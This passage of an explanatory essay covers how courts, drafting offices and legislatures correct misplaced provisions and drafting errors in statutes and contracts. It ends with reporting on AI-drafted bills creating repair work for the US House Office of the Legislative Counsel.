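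2. That the drafter and Parliament failed by oversight to achieve that purpose. Part I spells out its restrictions in section after section. Section 12, for example, requires the court's permission for an appeal. A drafter that careful would hardly abolish other appeals by an entry in a list of consequential amendments, especially as nothing in the Act made their abolition a consequence. The reports and consultation papers on the Bill had also gone through it clause by clause without suggesting any such change.
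3. The substance of what Parliament would have enacted if someone had noticed, though not the exact words. Nicholls confined paragraph (g) to decisions "under a section in that Part which provides for an appeal from such decision".

He thought the last condition crucial, because a court that guesses at the substance is making law. The bankruptcy lawyer in *Lamie* would have failed this condition because there were two plausible repairs, whereas in *Inco Europe* there was only one.

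Even when a court is sure of all three, it may have to refuse the correction because the change is too large or too far from Parliament's language, or because the subject, such as criminal penalties, calls for a strict reading. Neither problem arose here, and the other four judges agreed that Steinweg's appeal had been valid.

"Abundantly sure" sounds about as strict as the "absolutely clear" of American lawyers. The main difference is that Justice Souter relied on the enacted text alone, whereas Nicholls also relied on what official reports had left out. Such an omission is good evidence when experts have commented on every clause, as they had here, but it would be much weaker evidence for a bill that nobody had examined closely.

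### The repair that nearly repeated the mistake

*Inco Europe* settled how to read paragraph (g), but the faulty words stayed in the statute for another 25 years. The government first tried to write the decision into section 9. Clause 13 of its Arbitration Bill reused a sentence from other sections of Part I, which says that an appeal needs "the leave of the court". In Part I, "the court" means the High Court or a county court. The existing law also lets a party ask the Court of Appeal for permission, so the clause would have narrowed the right of appeal by accident, as the minister, Lord Ponsonby, explained in Hansard's *Arbitration Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

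Steinweg had done that after the judge turned it down. So a clause meant to confirm *Inco Europe* would have prevented the appeal in *Inco Europe*. The sentence had worked as intended in section 12 for years, and it would have had the wrong effect only because of where the drafter put it. Several senior lawyers in the House of Lords noticed the problem in time.

The government replaced the clause with what became section 13 of the *Arbitration Act 2025*, which corrects the error at its source. Section 13, in force since August 1, 2025, rewrites paragraph (g) to cover a decision only where Part I "makes provision about appeals from the decision". It also deletes paragraph 37(2) and corrects a matching drafting error that had affected Northern Ireland. The new wording avoids a possible objection to Nicholls's version. He had explained that no section of Part I creates an appeal, so someone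 reading as literally as Inco did could have argued that no section "provides for" one either.

### Borrowed definitions

English judges had not always accepted that they could do this. Rose (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses in the lecture *When Homer nods* a case about two district councils in which Lord Justice Denning said that judges should fill in gaps in legislation. Lord Simonds replied in the House of Lords that this was "a naked usurpation of the legislative function", and that Parliament should fix gaps by passing an amending Act. Rose doubts that judges can still rely on Parliament to do so, since it has "been a bit busy with other things".

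She cites *Pollen Estates v HMRC*, in which the Court of Appeal applied the three conditions. A tax relief covered land when "the purchaser" was a charity, but the wording seemed to give nothing to a charity that bought jointly with someone else. The court read in the words "to the extent that the purchaser is a charity", so the charity got relief on its share. The judges had to be confident that Parliament would have chosen words with that effect, but not those exact words.

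Other cases in the lecture show where correction becomes difficult. In Rose's experience, the most common cause of mistakes is one statute borrowing a definition from another by cross-reference. The definition works in the original statute but causes trouble in the new one, which makes it a kind of misplaced provision.

*PACCAR*, decided in 2023, was about companies that pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the damages. A rule restricting certain fee agreements applied to anyone offering "claims management services", a phrase defined in another Act. There, the definition only marked out a broad pool of services that a minister might later choose to regulate, so including "financial assistance" did no harm. In the fee rule, the same two words covered the funders and potentially made their agreements unenforceable, including the one behind the sub-postmasters' claim against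 the Post Office. The majority of the Supreme Court held that the definition had to be as broad in the fee rule as in the original Act.

A tribunal on which Rose sat reached a similar result for the McQuillans, a Belfast couple with a chain of sandwich shops. They could claim a tax relief on selling the company only if they had held at least 5% of its "ordinary share capital", a term borrowed from the Income Tax Act. Relatives had lent the business money and later swapped the loan for shares with no votes or dividends. The definition counted those shares, which took the couple below 5%. The tribunal recognised that the outcome might seem unfair but would not adjust the definition, because doing so would also have changed the many other tax rules that used it.

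The Supreme Court was bolder in *Moulsdale v HMRC*, where a borrowed phrase had made a tax rule circular. VAT was due on a land sale if the seller did not expect to charge it, and not due if he did. Both sides agreed that the rule did not work as written, and the judges gave the phrase a slightly different meaning from the one in the original regulations. A lecture can't show how often courts take each approach, but these examples suggest that judges are more willing to depart from a definition when the literal reading is nonsensical than when its result is only unwelcome.

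### A formula without brackets

Misplacement can also occur inside a single sentence. The formula in *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (House of Lords, 2009) set the price of a building site in Wandsworth, London, owned by Chartbrook. In October 2001 Persimmon, a house-builder, agreed to get planning permission, build and sell flats, and pay Chartbrook for the land.

Part of the price was £76.34 for every square foot of flats, which came to £4,683,565 for the 100 flats that the planners approved. The price also included an "Additional Residential Payment", defined as 23.4% of the price achieved for each flat "in excess of" its minimum guaranteed value "less the Costs and Incentives". A flat's minimum guaranteed value was its share of the fixed land price. Costs and incentives were what Persimmon spent to attract buyers, for example on better fittings, and came to less than £250,000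 for all the flats.

The parties disagreed about what the 23.4% applied to. Let $P$ be the price of a flat, $M$ its minimum guaranteed value and $C$ the costs and incentives. Chartbrook read the definition as

$$0.234 \times (P - M - C),$$

and Persimmon read it as

$$0.234 \times (P - C) - M,$$

with nothing payable if the result was negative. When they signed, the parties expected a flat of 700 square feet to sell for about £200,000. For that flat $M$ is £53,438. The first two rows of the table apply the formulas to such a flat with no incentives, and the last two use the figures that the parties agreed for the whole development.

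| | Chartbrook's reading | Persimmon's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payment if the flat sells for £200,000 | £34,296 | Nothing |
| Extra payment if it sells for £250,000 | £45,996 | £5,062 |
| Extra payment for all the flats | £4,484,862 | £897,051 |
| The same with the fixed £4,683,565 | £9,168,427 | £5,580,616 |

Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, said that Chartbrook's reading fit the grammar better. Lord Walker would have guessed the same from the words alone, and he added that mathematical notation would have removed the ambiguity. The trial judge and two of the three Court of Appeal judges ruled for Chartbrook, and one of them called the definition "clear, certain and unambiguous".

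The House of Lords unanimously ruled for Persimmon because Chartbrook's reading made no commercial sense. The contract's labels described a guaranteed minimum and a possible addition, and another paragraph gave a date for paying the addition "if any". On Chartbrook's reading, the addition was due whenever a flat sold for more than £53,438, about a quarter of the expected price, so in practice it was always due. Hoffmann asked why anyone guarding against a collapse in the housing market would have picked such an exact figure. The figure made sense only as the value of the land under a flat, but Chartbrook subtracted it from the price of the whole flat. Persimmon compared it with a share of the price, so the addition was due only if a flat sold for more than about £228,000, a little above what the parties had expected.

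Hoffmann accepted that a court can correct a contract in this way only if there is clearly a mistake and it is clear what the correction should be. A judge can look at the background to the deal as well as the document when deciding whether there was a mistake. Hoffmann put no limit on "the amount of red ink" a court may use. This gives courts more freedom than Nicholls's rule for statutes, where a change can be too big even if the judges are sure of it.

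The requirement of a clear mistake is less strict than it sounds, since three of the nine judges who heard the case saw no mistake. Hoffmann conceded that judges will sometimes disagree about this and that no statement of principle can prevent it. He attributed the error to careless drafting that no one noticed, and the contract's history supports him. Persimmon's own solicitors wrote the definition in their first draft, and when the parties later renegotiated the figures, they changed only the percentage in it.

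### "Landlord" for "tenant"

A simpler mistake led to *Littman v Aspen Oil*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2005. Aspen Oil rented an office floor in London for five years at £66,024 a year. Clause 10, quoted in Estates Gazette's *Littman and another v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd*, let either side end the lease after three years by giving six months' notice. "In the case of a notice given by the landlord", the lease would end only if the tenant had paid the rent and kept its other promises.

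The sentence reads fluently, but it attaches the condition to the wrong party. Landlords commonly let a tenant leave early only if it has met its obligations. As written, a tenant in breach could leave by giving proper notice, while the landlords could not end the lease early if the tenant was in breach. Aspen Oil gave notice, and the landlords objected that it had broken its obligations.

Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd (2005)*, a summary by a set of barristers, reports that the tenant admitted the clause was commercial nonsense. Its lawyers argued that the drafter might have made a different mistake, in which case nobody could know the right correction and the clause was void. The same argument worked in *Lamie*. It failed here because the tenant's theory required an error affecting whole lines of text, while the landlords' required only one wrong word. The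 court called the alternative "fanciful" and read "landlord" as "tenant". Another possible mistake therefore prevents a correction only if it is a likely one.

### Rectification: changing the document

A party that cannot show an obvious mistake can ask for rectification, a court order that changes the contract's wording to match what the parties agreed. For a mistake both sides shared, Hoffmann set out four requirements from an earlier case: the parties had a common intention on the point, they expressed it outwardly, it lasted until they signed, and the document failed by mistake to record it. Proving a common intention may be harder when software wrote the clause.

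If only one side was mistaken, the court has to be careful not to impose terms that the other side never meant to accept. In the lecture *Does Rectification require Rectifying?*, Toulson (2013), another Supreme Court justice, explains that the mistaken party normally has to prove that the other side actually knew of the mistake and signed without mentioning it. Suspicion may be enough if the other side also made misleading statements to hide the mistake. *Littman* came close to this. According to a case note, *Littman, Young v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd*, the tenant's solicitor had spotted the wrong word, and the trial judge would have rectified the lease if necessary. Most of the appeal judges were inclined to agree, even though the tenant had never accepted the corrected condition.

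| | Correction by interpretation | Rectification, shared mistake | Rectification, one-sided mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a party must prove | A clear mistake and a clear correction | A common intention that lasted until signing and that the document fails to record | Its own mistake, and that the other side knew and stayed silent |
| Can negotiations show what the parties meant? | No | Yes | Yes |
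| What the court does | Reads the same words differently | Changes the words | Changes the words |

The difference in evidence matters most when the contract still makes sense despite the mistake. In the supply agreement with the misplaced cap, clause 9.4 limits liability for leaks, and a judge who had only the contract and its general background might well think the parties wanted that. An email in which both sides agreed to cap liability for defective goods would show the mistake, but only a court considering rectification could use it for that purpose.

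Hoffmann accepted that negotiations are sometimes helpful but defended the ban on using them to interpret a contract on practical grounds. Without it, lawyers would have to read all the correspondence in every dispute, most of it would show only what each side hoped for, and someone who bought the contract later would never have seen it. Critics reply that the judge usually sees the letters anyway, because lawyers claim rectification as an alternative. That happened in *Chartbrook*, where Baroness Hale admitted that she would not have found it "quite so easy" to reach her conclusion without knowing what the parties had agreed in their negotiations.

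American courts call the remedy reformation, and their rule for one-sided mistakes is close to the English one. A Delaware case concerned real estate ventures between investors affiliated with a firm called ASB and a manager, Scion. Their agreements contained "waterfall" provisions, which list who gets paid and in what order when a venture distributes money, so a payment of the correct amount can be in the wrong position. Justia's *ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund v. Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC* reports that these provisions entitled Scion to its incentive payment even if the venture lost money. The trial court found "clear and convincing evidence" of a mistake and reformed the agreements. Delaware's Supreme Court agreed that Scion's side had knowingly kept silent. According to Justia's *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund*, the court also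 held that carelessness in missing an error does not normally prevent reformation. A party that signed without reading closely can therefore still have the contract corrected if it can prove what the deal was.

### Whether *Chartbrook* blurs the two remedies

Hoffmann insisted that correction by interpretation is not "a summary version of an action for rectification". In his view, the judge is working out what a reasonable reader would take the parties to mean. Toulson disagreed, and thought that reading a contract against the meaning of its words rewrites it "in all but name". He cited two lawyers who drew opposite conclusions from the overlap between interpretation and rectification. Andrew Burrows wrote in 2007 that generous interpretation was making rectification "largely superfluous", though he expected the ban on using negotiations to interpret contracts to disappear soon, and *Chartbrook*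 kept it. Sir Richard Buxton argued in 2010 that rectification should take over whenever a document fails to record what the parties agreed, because a court hearing a rectification claim can look at all the evidence.

There is a good practical case for Buxton's view. Rectification is a discretionary remedy, so a court can refuse it or attach conditions to protect an innocent lender or buyer who relied on the written words. Correction by interpretation has no such safeguard. But rectification for a shared mistake has required an earlier consensus, and some contracts contain an obvious slip on a point the parties never discussed. *Littman* seems to have involved such a contract. Toulson would have allowed rectification for a plain textual error even without an earlier consensus.

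Hoffmann also said, without needing to decide the point, that Persimmon would have been entitled to rectification if it had lost on interpretation. This was the more controversial part of the case. In a letter of May 2001, Persimmon had offered a percentage of sales if the project did better than expected, and Chartbrook had accepted in principle. Chartbrook's two principals said they had understood the offer the way they later read the contract. The trial judge believed them, although one had noted the £228,000 threshold on his copy and could not explain why. Hoffmann thought the test was how a reasonable observer would have understood the letter, whatever the principals believed, and the contract did not match that understanding.

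Toulson objected that this could bind someone to a bargain they had never intended. Suppose that A and B exchange letters that they understand differently, and neither misleads the other. They then sign a contract that says what B intended. If a reasonable observer would have read the letters A's way, a court applying Hoffmann's test would rewrite the contract to match A's reading, and B would be held to terms B never meant to accept.

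Toulson had faced the problem as a judge in *Daventry District Council v Daventry & District Housing*. A council was transferring its housing and housing staff to a new company, and the staff pension fund was £2.4 million short. The negotiators agreed to cut the price by £2.4 million and have the company fill the gap. But the final contract made the council fill it, so the council would have paid twice. Toulson described that contract as "crystal clear" as a matter of language, yet the council's negotiator approved it without noticing the change. The company's negotiator had misinformed its board about the deal, so the board thought the clause was right. The appeal court applied Hoffmann's test and rectified the contract by two votes to one. Toulson was in the majority because he thought the result just, but he doubted the test.

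In 2019 the Court of Appeal reviewed the history of rectification in *FSHC v GLAS* and declined to follow Hoffmann, as Shaw Mellors explains in *Rectifying Rectification*. The case note *Rectification* quotes the new rule. If the parties had already made a binding contract, the later document has to match it. If they had not, they must actually have had the same intention and have understood from their communications that they shared it.

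Persimmon would probably have failed that test, since the May letter was only an agreement in principle and the trial judge had found that Chartbrook's principals understood it differently. A claim based on one-sided mistake would also have failed, because Chartbrook did not know that Persimmon was mistaken. Persimmon would then have had to rely on correction by interpretation, for which the judges had to ignore the negotiations that Hale said made the matter "crystal clear".

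## Corrections made by drafting offices and legislatures

A court can correct a drafting error only after someone sues over it, and the parties in *Chartbrook* waited about eight years between signing and judgment. Errors in statutes can also be corrected without a lawsuit. A drafting office can fix a bill before the legislature sees it, a revisor (the official who prepares the published statutes) can correct listed kinds of clerical error afterwards, and the legislature can pass another law. But drafting offices and revisors deal mostly with form, so the legislature usually has to correct a misplaced provision.

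### Nevada: asking the author

Every Nevada bill goes to the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's drafting lawyer, before a member introduces it. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Determination of form and correction of mistakes by Legislative Counsel*, the Counsel may correct spelling, the enacting clause, mistakes in section numbers and in references to them, and other departures from the required form. If the Counsel thinks a correction could count "in any manner" as more than a change of form, the bill's author must consent first.

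That threshold is low, but applying it takes little effort at this stage because the author is still available to ask. If a bill adds an exemption for charities to section 15, on record-keeping, and the Counsel suspects that it belongs with the fees in section 51, the Counsel can settle the question with a phone call, which the judges in *Lamie* could not do. But the Counsel has to notice the problem first, and an exemption in the wrong section can be correct in form. Noticing takes time, so the workload of the US House's drafting office will matter once AI-drafted bills start arriving there.

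### Maine: eleven kinds of correction

The power to correct is narrower after enactment. The Maine Legislature's *Administrative changes and corrections* lists eleven things that the state's revisor may change in the published statutes without a vote. The revisor may change misspellings, capitalization, punctuation, gender-specific terms, and the grammar around a name that a later law has changed. The revisor may also replace phrases like "effective date of this Act" with the actual date, edit headings, fix duplicate section numbers, correct "erroneous amending clauses" and the notes on a section's history, and update cross-references to sections that have moved or been renumbered. The remaining item covers "obvious clerical, typographical or grammatical errors".

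These corrections may not change what the law means. If the revisor changes the meaning by accident, the change counts as a clerical error and has no effect. Similarly, the insurance power of 1916 remained law although the compilers of the United States Code dropped it in 1952. A revisor who doubts whether the list covers a correction must put it in a bill for the legislature rather than make it.

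Most misplaced provisions fall outside these powers, because putting them right changes who has a right or a duty.

| Error in a statute | Can Maine's revisor correct it? |
|---|---|
| A refund right for every customer stands in a section on business customers | No, because moving it gives more people the right |
| An exemption from fees lands in the section on record-keeping | Almost certainly not, because moving it changes who pays |
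| A reference still points to section 8 after section 8 has become section 9 | Yes |
| A reference pointed to the wrong section from the start | Only if the slip is obvious and the correction leaves the meaning alone |
| A penalty falls on a "distributor" when the legislature had only dealers in mind | No |
| A definition for the whole Act opens with "In this section" | No |

A reference that was wrong from the start is harder to handle. Correcting it arguably changes nothing if a court would read it as corrected anyway, but the revisor has to predict what the court would do. Punctuation is on Maine's list, but two courts read the 1916 quotation marks in opposite ways, so a revisor bound by Maine's rule would have had to leave them alone and propose a bill.

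The power to change headings could even make a misplaced provision harder to notice. A revisor who finds a general refund right under "Business customers" might reasonably widen the heading to "Customers". Later readers would then lose the best clue that the refund right was in the wrong place.

### A missing entry in the US tax code

The legislature has to make any correction that changes the meaning of the enacted text. In US tax law this is called a technical correction. Gravelle (2021), in *"Technical Corrections" and Other Revisions to the 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)*, notes that the term has no formal definition. People generally use it for an uncontroversial change that makes the text match what Congress originally meant, and some add that it should not affect revenue. Other countries pass such laws too, as Estonia did for its gambling tax.

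The best-known recent American example concerns the cost of renovating shops, offices and restaurants. A business usually has to depreciate a building, which means deducting part of its cost from taxable income each year over a period set by the tax code. That period is 39 years for most nonresidential buildings. Congress allowed 15 years for some interior improvements, starting with leased premises and restaurants in 2004 and adding shops in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Depreciation of Qualified Improvement Property* (2020) explains that in 2015 Congress created a broader category, "qualified improvement property", for most interior work on nonresidential buildings. Work in this category got the 15-year period only if it also fit one of the three older categories.

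The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017 merged all four categories into the broad one, qualified improvement property. The drafters removed the older categories, which had been the only way to get a 15-year depreciation period, but forgot to add qualified improvement property to the list of 15-year property. It therefore fell into the 39-year class with the buildings themselves. Hatch, Grassley and colleagues (2018), in *Finance Committee Republicans Clarify Intent of 3 TCJA Sections*, also reported a typographical error in a cross-reference. The error left the period at 40 years, instead of the 20 Congress had intended, under the alternative depreciation system, a slower schedule that real estate businesses could use to avoid new limits on deducting interest.

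The omission became much more expensive because the same Act let businesses deduct 100% of an asset's cost in the first year, up from 50%, but only if the asset's depreciation period was 20 years or less. Renovations had a 39-year period, so they didn't qualify.

Suppose a restaurant chain spent $3.9 million on new dining rooms, too much to qualify for a separate allowance that still covered smaller projects. Leaving aside the rules on part years, Congress meant the chain to deduct the full amount in the first year, but the Act as written allowed only $100,000 a year for 39 years. The chain was worse off than before the reform, when it could have deducted $2.08 million in the first year (half the cost, plus a fifteenth of the rest). The total deduction would eventually be the same, but the delay costs the chain money. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the full deduction saves $819,000 immediately,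 while 39 annual savings of $21,000, starting now, are worth about $375,000 at an interest rate of 5%.

Congress's intent was in little doubt. The conference report, in which negotiators from the two chambers explain the final bill, provided for "a general 15-year MACRS recovery period for qualified improvement property", MACRS being the ordinary depreciation system. Hatch and colleagues, 14 Republican senators, cited that passage in a letter to the Treasury eight months after the Act became law. The letter alone would be weak evidence, since legislators can misremember or reinterpret what they voted for, but the conference report dates from the time of the vote. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told a House hearing in February 2018 that the error "obviously was unintended", according to the Real Estate Roundtable's industry newsletter, *Roundtable Weekly*.

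Yet the Act itself gives no sign of a mistake. In *Lamie* a missing "or" showed that there was an error, but this text works as written, because a renovation is part of a building and it makes some sense to depreciate both over 39 years. A judge who refused to look at committee papers would have had little reason to suspect an error. The Treasury did not correct it by regulation. According to York's *Retail Glitch Awaits Congressional Fix*, the Treasury noted in its final regulations that only legislation could do that.

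### Why the repair took 27 months

Congress was able to fix another mistake in the 2017 Act more quickly. The "grain glitch" gave farmers a much larger deduction for selling to cooperatives than for selling to anyone else. Congress reached a compromise and corrected it in March 2018, three months after the Act passed, while the renovation error stayed in the law until March 2020.

The main obstacle to the repair was that it needed votes from the law's opponents. Senate Republicans had passed the law without any Democratic votes but needed some to correct it (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Retailers fume over tax-law typo that makes renovations pricier*). Roll Call's *Businesses hit by mistaken tax penalty seek help from Congress* (2020) reports that House Democrats saw the errors as a Republican problem and wanted something in return for fixing them. Republicans had behaved the same way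 over the Affordable Care Act. In Law360's *No Easy Fixes for Problems in Republicans' $1.5T Tax Cut* (2018), a former congressional tax lawyer said technical corrections to that Act failed for lack of bipartisan agreement. Congress did not change the wording disputed in *King v. Burwell*, and the question went to the Supreme Court.

Writing corrections was comparatively easy, but agreement that a provision is a mistake evidently does not guarantee the votes to change it. By January 2019 congressional and Treasury staff had written a full set of corrections, which the outgoing Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee published as the *Tax Technical and Clerical Corrections Act Discussion Draft* (2019). A separate bill on renovations never left committee, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ (2020). In December 2019 the parties fought over the error in talks on taxes and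 spending, and left the fix out. That month they did repeal a tax on the parking that churches provide for employees, which Gravelle counts among the provisions outside the corrections draft, at an estimated cost of $1.87 billion over ten years.

Congress finally made the repair in section 2307 of the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law. According to Strategic Finance, the section adds qualified improvement property to the list of 15-year property, retroactively to the start of 2018, as if the 2017 Act had included it. It also adds a new condition to the definition, that the improvement be "made by the taxpayer". The CARES Act also corrected one word in another provision. New limits on deducting past losses had applied to tax years "ending" after December 31, 2017, when Congress meant years "beginning" after that date, so companies whose tax year straddled the new year came under the limits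 too early.

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of the delay. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Business Coalition Urges Congress to Correct Cost Recovery Period* quotes a letter that blamed the error for lost jobs, lower property values and reduced fire safety, but the letter came from businesses that stood to gain from the correction. The administrative cost is better documented. While waiting for the correction, some tenants paid for studies to find parts of a renovation that they could depreciate faster, Accounting Today reports. Afterwards, businesses had to amend old returns or use a special procedure that the tax authority issued in April 2020, the Journal of Accountancy explains. A retroactive law can refund tax on renovations that went ahead, but it doesn't reverse owners' decisions to put off renovations in 2018 and 2019.

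### A committee that publishes its counts

Legislatures can also look for errors systematically. In the UK, ministers make detailed rules called statutory instruments under powers given by an Act. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses of Parliament, examines the legal quality of almost all general instruments, but not their policy. It can draw Parliament's attention to an instrument on several grounds, including that "its drafting appears to be defective". Hansard (1967) records the House of Commons adding that ground to an earlier committee's list.

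When the Committee suspects a defect, it asks the responsible department for a written explanation, then publishes the reply with its own verdict. For small, obvious errors, the Committee's lawyers instead write to the department, which may be able to issue a correction slip.

The simplest defects are visible in the text. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Second Report of Session 2026–27* covers tumble dryer rules that set starting dates for three nonexistent paragraphs, regulation 16(4)(a) to (c). Another regulation gave a period "beginning with" two different dates and no end. The department admitted both errors.

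Other defects show up only when someone compares the text with a statement of its purpose. In one example from the same report, the wrong scope words misplaced an amendment to the rules on a disability benefit. A general provision gave every amendment the same territorial reach as the rules it amended, so the new rule covered Scotland because the old ones did. The explanatory memorandum, which departments publish with an instrument, gave the reach as England and Wales only. The department accepted that the text was wrong but believed that the benefit's residence conditions would prevent any practical effect.

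The Committee also treats drafting as defective when it fails to achieve the stated policy. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Forty-sixth Report of Session 2024–26* criticizes new rules that, in certain cases, allowed oral parole hearings only in "exceptional circumstances". According to the memorandum, the rules followed a Supreme Court judgment, but that judgment requires a hearing whenever fairness to the prisoner calls for one. The department defended its wording.

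The same report describes a correction that introduced a new error. The Committee had criticized a housing department instrument in which a transitional rule started too early. The department added a clause on starting dates to a later instrument to avoid repeating the mistake, but the clause brought one regulation into force a day before the definitions that regulation relied on. The government's Arbitration Bill had gone wrong in a similar way.

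*Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments in April 2026, gives the latest figures for a full session. In the 2024–26 session the Committee examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138, about 10%. It found defective drafting in 49 of them, or about one in 27 examined. It also made 52 reports for failure to follow proper legislative practice and 21 for doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the rule; some instruments fell under more than one ground. Rates varied widely by department, with 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments reported but only 4 of the Treasury's 140.

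These counts cover only the errors that careful readers found, so the true number is at least as high. They leave out slips the lawyers handled by letter, and they don't separate misplaced provisions from other defects. They offer some support for early checking. Nearly all the instruments the Committee reported either became law on signature or needed no parliamentary procedure. When an instrument needs Parliament's approval in draft, departments routinely send it to the Committee's lawyers beforehand, and only one such draft was among the 138. The Committee does not publish a separate total for these drafts, so the two groups' error rates are unknown.

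In a response that the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments published in July 2026, ministers said departments were revising their internal checks, updating their training and involving senior staff more. But departments do not always correct the errors the Committee finds. In 2025 the Committee reported an error in the Department for Transport's rules on light dues, the charges that ships pay towards lighthouses, and the department promised to correct it "at the earliest opportunity". The department amended the same rules in 2026 but left the error in place, and apologized when the Committee asked why.

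## AI-drafted bills at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel

A drafting office can correct a misplaced provision more easily than a court or a legislature, because it can still ask the people who wanted the provision. In the US House of Representatives, nonpartisan lawyers at the Office of the Legislative Counsel write bills and amendments for members of both parties. Some of the requests they receive now come with finished text from a language model. In August 2026 Politico reported on the results, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Their main complaint was that fixing an AI-drafted bill can take longer than writing a new one.

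### The office and its workload

Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, describes the office's mission as helping the House achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". A misplaced provision can be clear and coherent, so "faithful" is the important word here. To draft faithfully, the lawyers have to find out what a member wants, which they do partly in drafting sessions with the member's staff.

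In the 118th Congress (2023–24), the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than in 2015–16. Amendments put cross-references at particular risk because many people are changing the same text at once. The 2025 defense authorization bill grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484 after the House agreed to 338 amendments.

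The office has hired lawyers to keep up. Ballou (2024), in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, requested $15.3 million for fiscal year 2025, and Burke, his successor, requested $18.4 million for the following year. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarizes Politico's article, Burke testified in March 2026 that the office had 78 attorneys, 59% more than in the 116th Congress (2019–20), but that their average experience had fallen by 22%. Some 58% had less than ten years' service, compared with 40% in 2018. A lawyer who has worked on one statute for decades is more likely to notice an exemption in the wrong section. Burke also described a "training bottleneck", in which the experts on an area of law also have to train the newcomers.

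In April 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" track, in which the office puts a client's existing legislative text into the proper form without any legal review. He explained that not all clients want a full review, and the track leaves the lawyers more time for those who do. If a model had put an exemption for charities in a section on record-keeping when it belonged with the fees, the exemption would stay in the wrong section and the bill would look more professional.

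### Repairing a finished draft

One person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to start from scratch. Four House staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine there. Some of the text comes from outside Congress. Gizmodo quotes one of Politico's anonymous sources on people and organizations "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself".

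The order of the work probably explains why editing a draft takes longer than writing one. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the methods of Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members might first discuss a proposal as a concept, without any text. Hussey then grilled their staff on the policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and John Buckley wrote the statutory language only after that, so they knew what each sentence was for.

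A lawyer who receives a finished AI draft has to infer the policy from text that may misstate it. The lawyer has to check every citation and definition, and ask the staff about choices that perhaps nobody made on purpose, such as putting an exemption in one section rather than another. If the answers don't match the draft, much of the work is wasted. Rough notes from an aide would be quicker to use, since their gaps show what the aide had not decided.

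Long before chatbots, legislative text was in some cases written before the policy was settled. In the mid-1990s the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes, began requiring legislative language before it would consider a proposal, and outside groups increasingly supplied their own. Burke wrote in March 2026 that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He said of AI, "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload."

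Nobody has published a count of errors in AI-drafted bills or the hours lawyers spend on them. The claim about repair time comes from one anonymous person. Several of Politico's other sources were also anonymous because they lacked permission to speak on the record, and Burke declined to comment. Their accounts make it likely that some AI drafts are slow to repair, but not that most are.

Politico also reported that neither chamber has voted on a bill that turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is only mildly reassuring, because a single AI-written subsection in an otherwise human-written bill could be misplaced, and a staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

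### Which of the reported errors are misplaced provisions

Politico's sources described three kinds of error. First, Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI has trouble choosing whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion from income or a grant.

Whether a bill uses a credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant makes a large difference to the people it is supposed to help. For a family that pays income tax at 22%, a $1,000 credit cuts its tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction or exclusion lowers its taxable income by that amount and saves $220. A $1,000 grant is worth $1,000 even to a family that owes no tax, for whom an ordinary credit is worth nothing.

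Picking the wrong kind of tax break is usually a mistake about policy. If an aide asks a chatbot for "a tax break for carers" and gets a deduction, the text may be where a deduction belongs. Nobody had decided on a credit, so the text doesn't misstate an earlier decision, and it would be hard to call the result a scrivener's error. If the member had settled on a credit and the model wrote the rule into the part of the tax code on deductions, the provision would be misplaced. TaxProf Blog points out that the distinctions between kinds of tax break confused congressional staff well before generative AI.

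The second error is in a definition. A bill that defines "State" as the 50 states can shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal program. Suppose a bill divides $510 million equally among the "States", and its sponsor meant to include DC. With 51 recipients, each would get $10 million. With 50, each gets $10.2 million and DC gets nothing, so no state has a reason to complain.

When a model writes a new definition too narrowly, the fault is an omission, because the definition is in the right place but has the wrong content. A bill can produce the same exclusion without defining anything. If an amendment adds the program to an existing Act, the program takes on that Act's definition of "State", which may have suited the Act's original purpose. That would be a misplaced provision of the kind Lady Rose's lecture on borrowed definitions described. A reviewer who reads only the new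 text would not see the definition.

Wrong statutory citations, the third error, come closest to misplacement. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called them "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Some are invented, but those that point to a real section, but the wrong one, are misplaced provisions. They do the most harm in an amending instruction, because the bill then changes the wrong law.

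A bill can also quote the right words but amend the wrong document. Title 12 of the United States Code is not itself enacted law, so a bill to change the 1916 insurance power should amend the underlying Act. A model that has seen the Code far more often than the Act could easily write an instruction to amend the Code instead, and the instruction would look correct to most readers.

### Why requests rose by 72% and by 5.7%

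Politico's article cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, a figure from Burke's 2025 testimony. His 2026 testimony gave a rise of 5.7%. Both figures compare the current Congress, which began in January 2025, with the previous one, but the first covers 60 days and the second 13 months. Subtracting the 60-day counts from the 13-month counts shows how requests changed after the first 60 days.

| Requests to the office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
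|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
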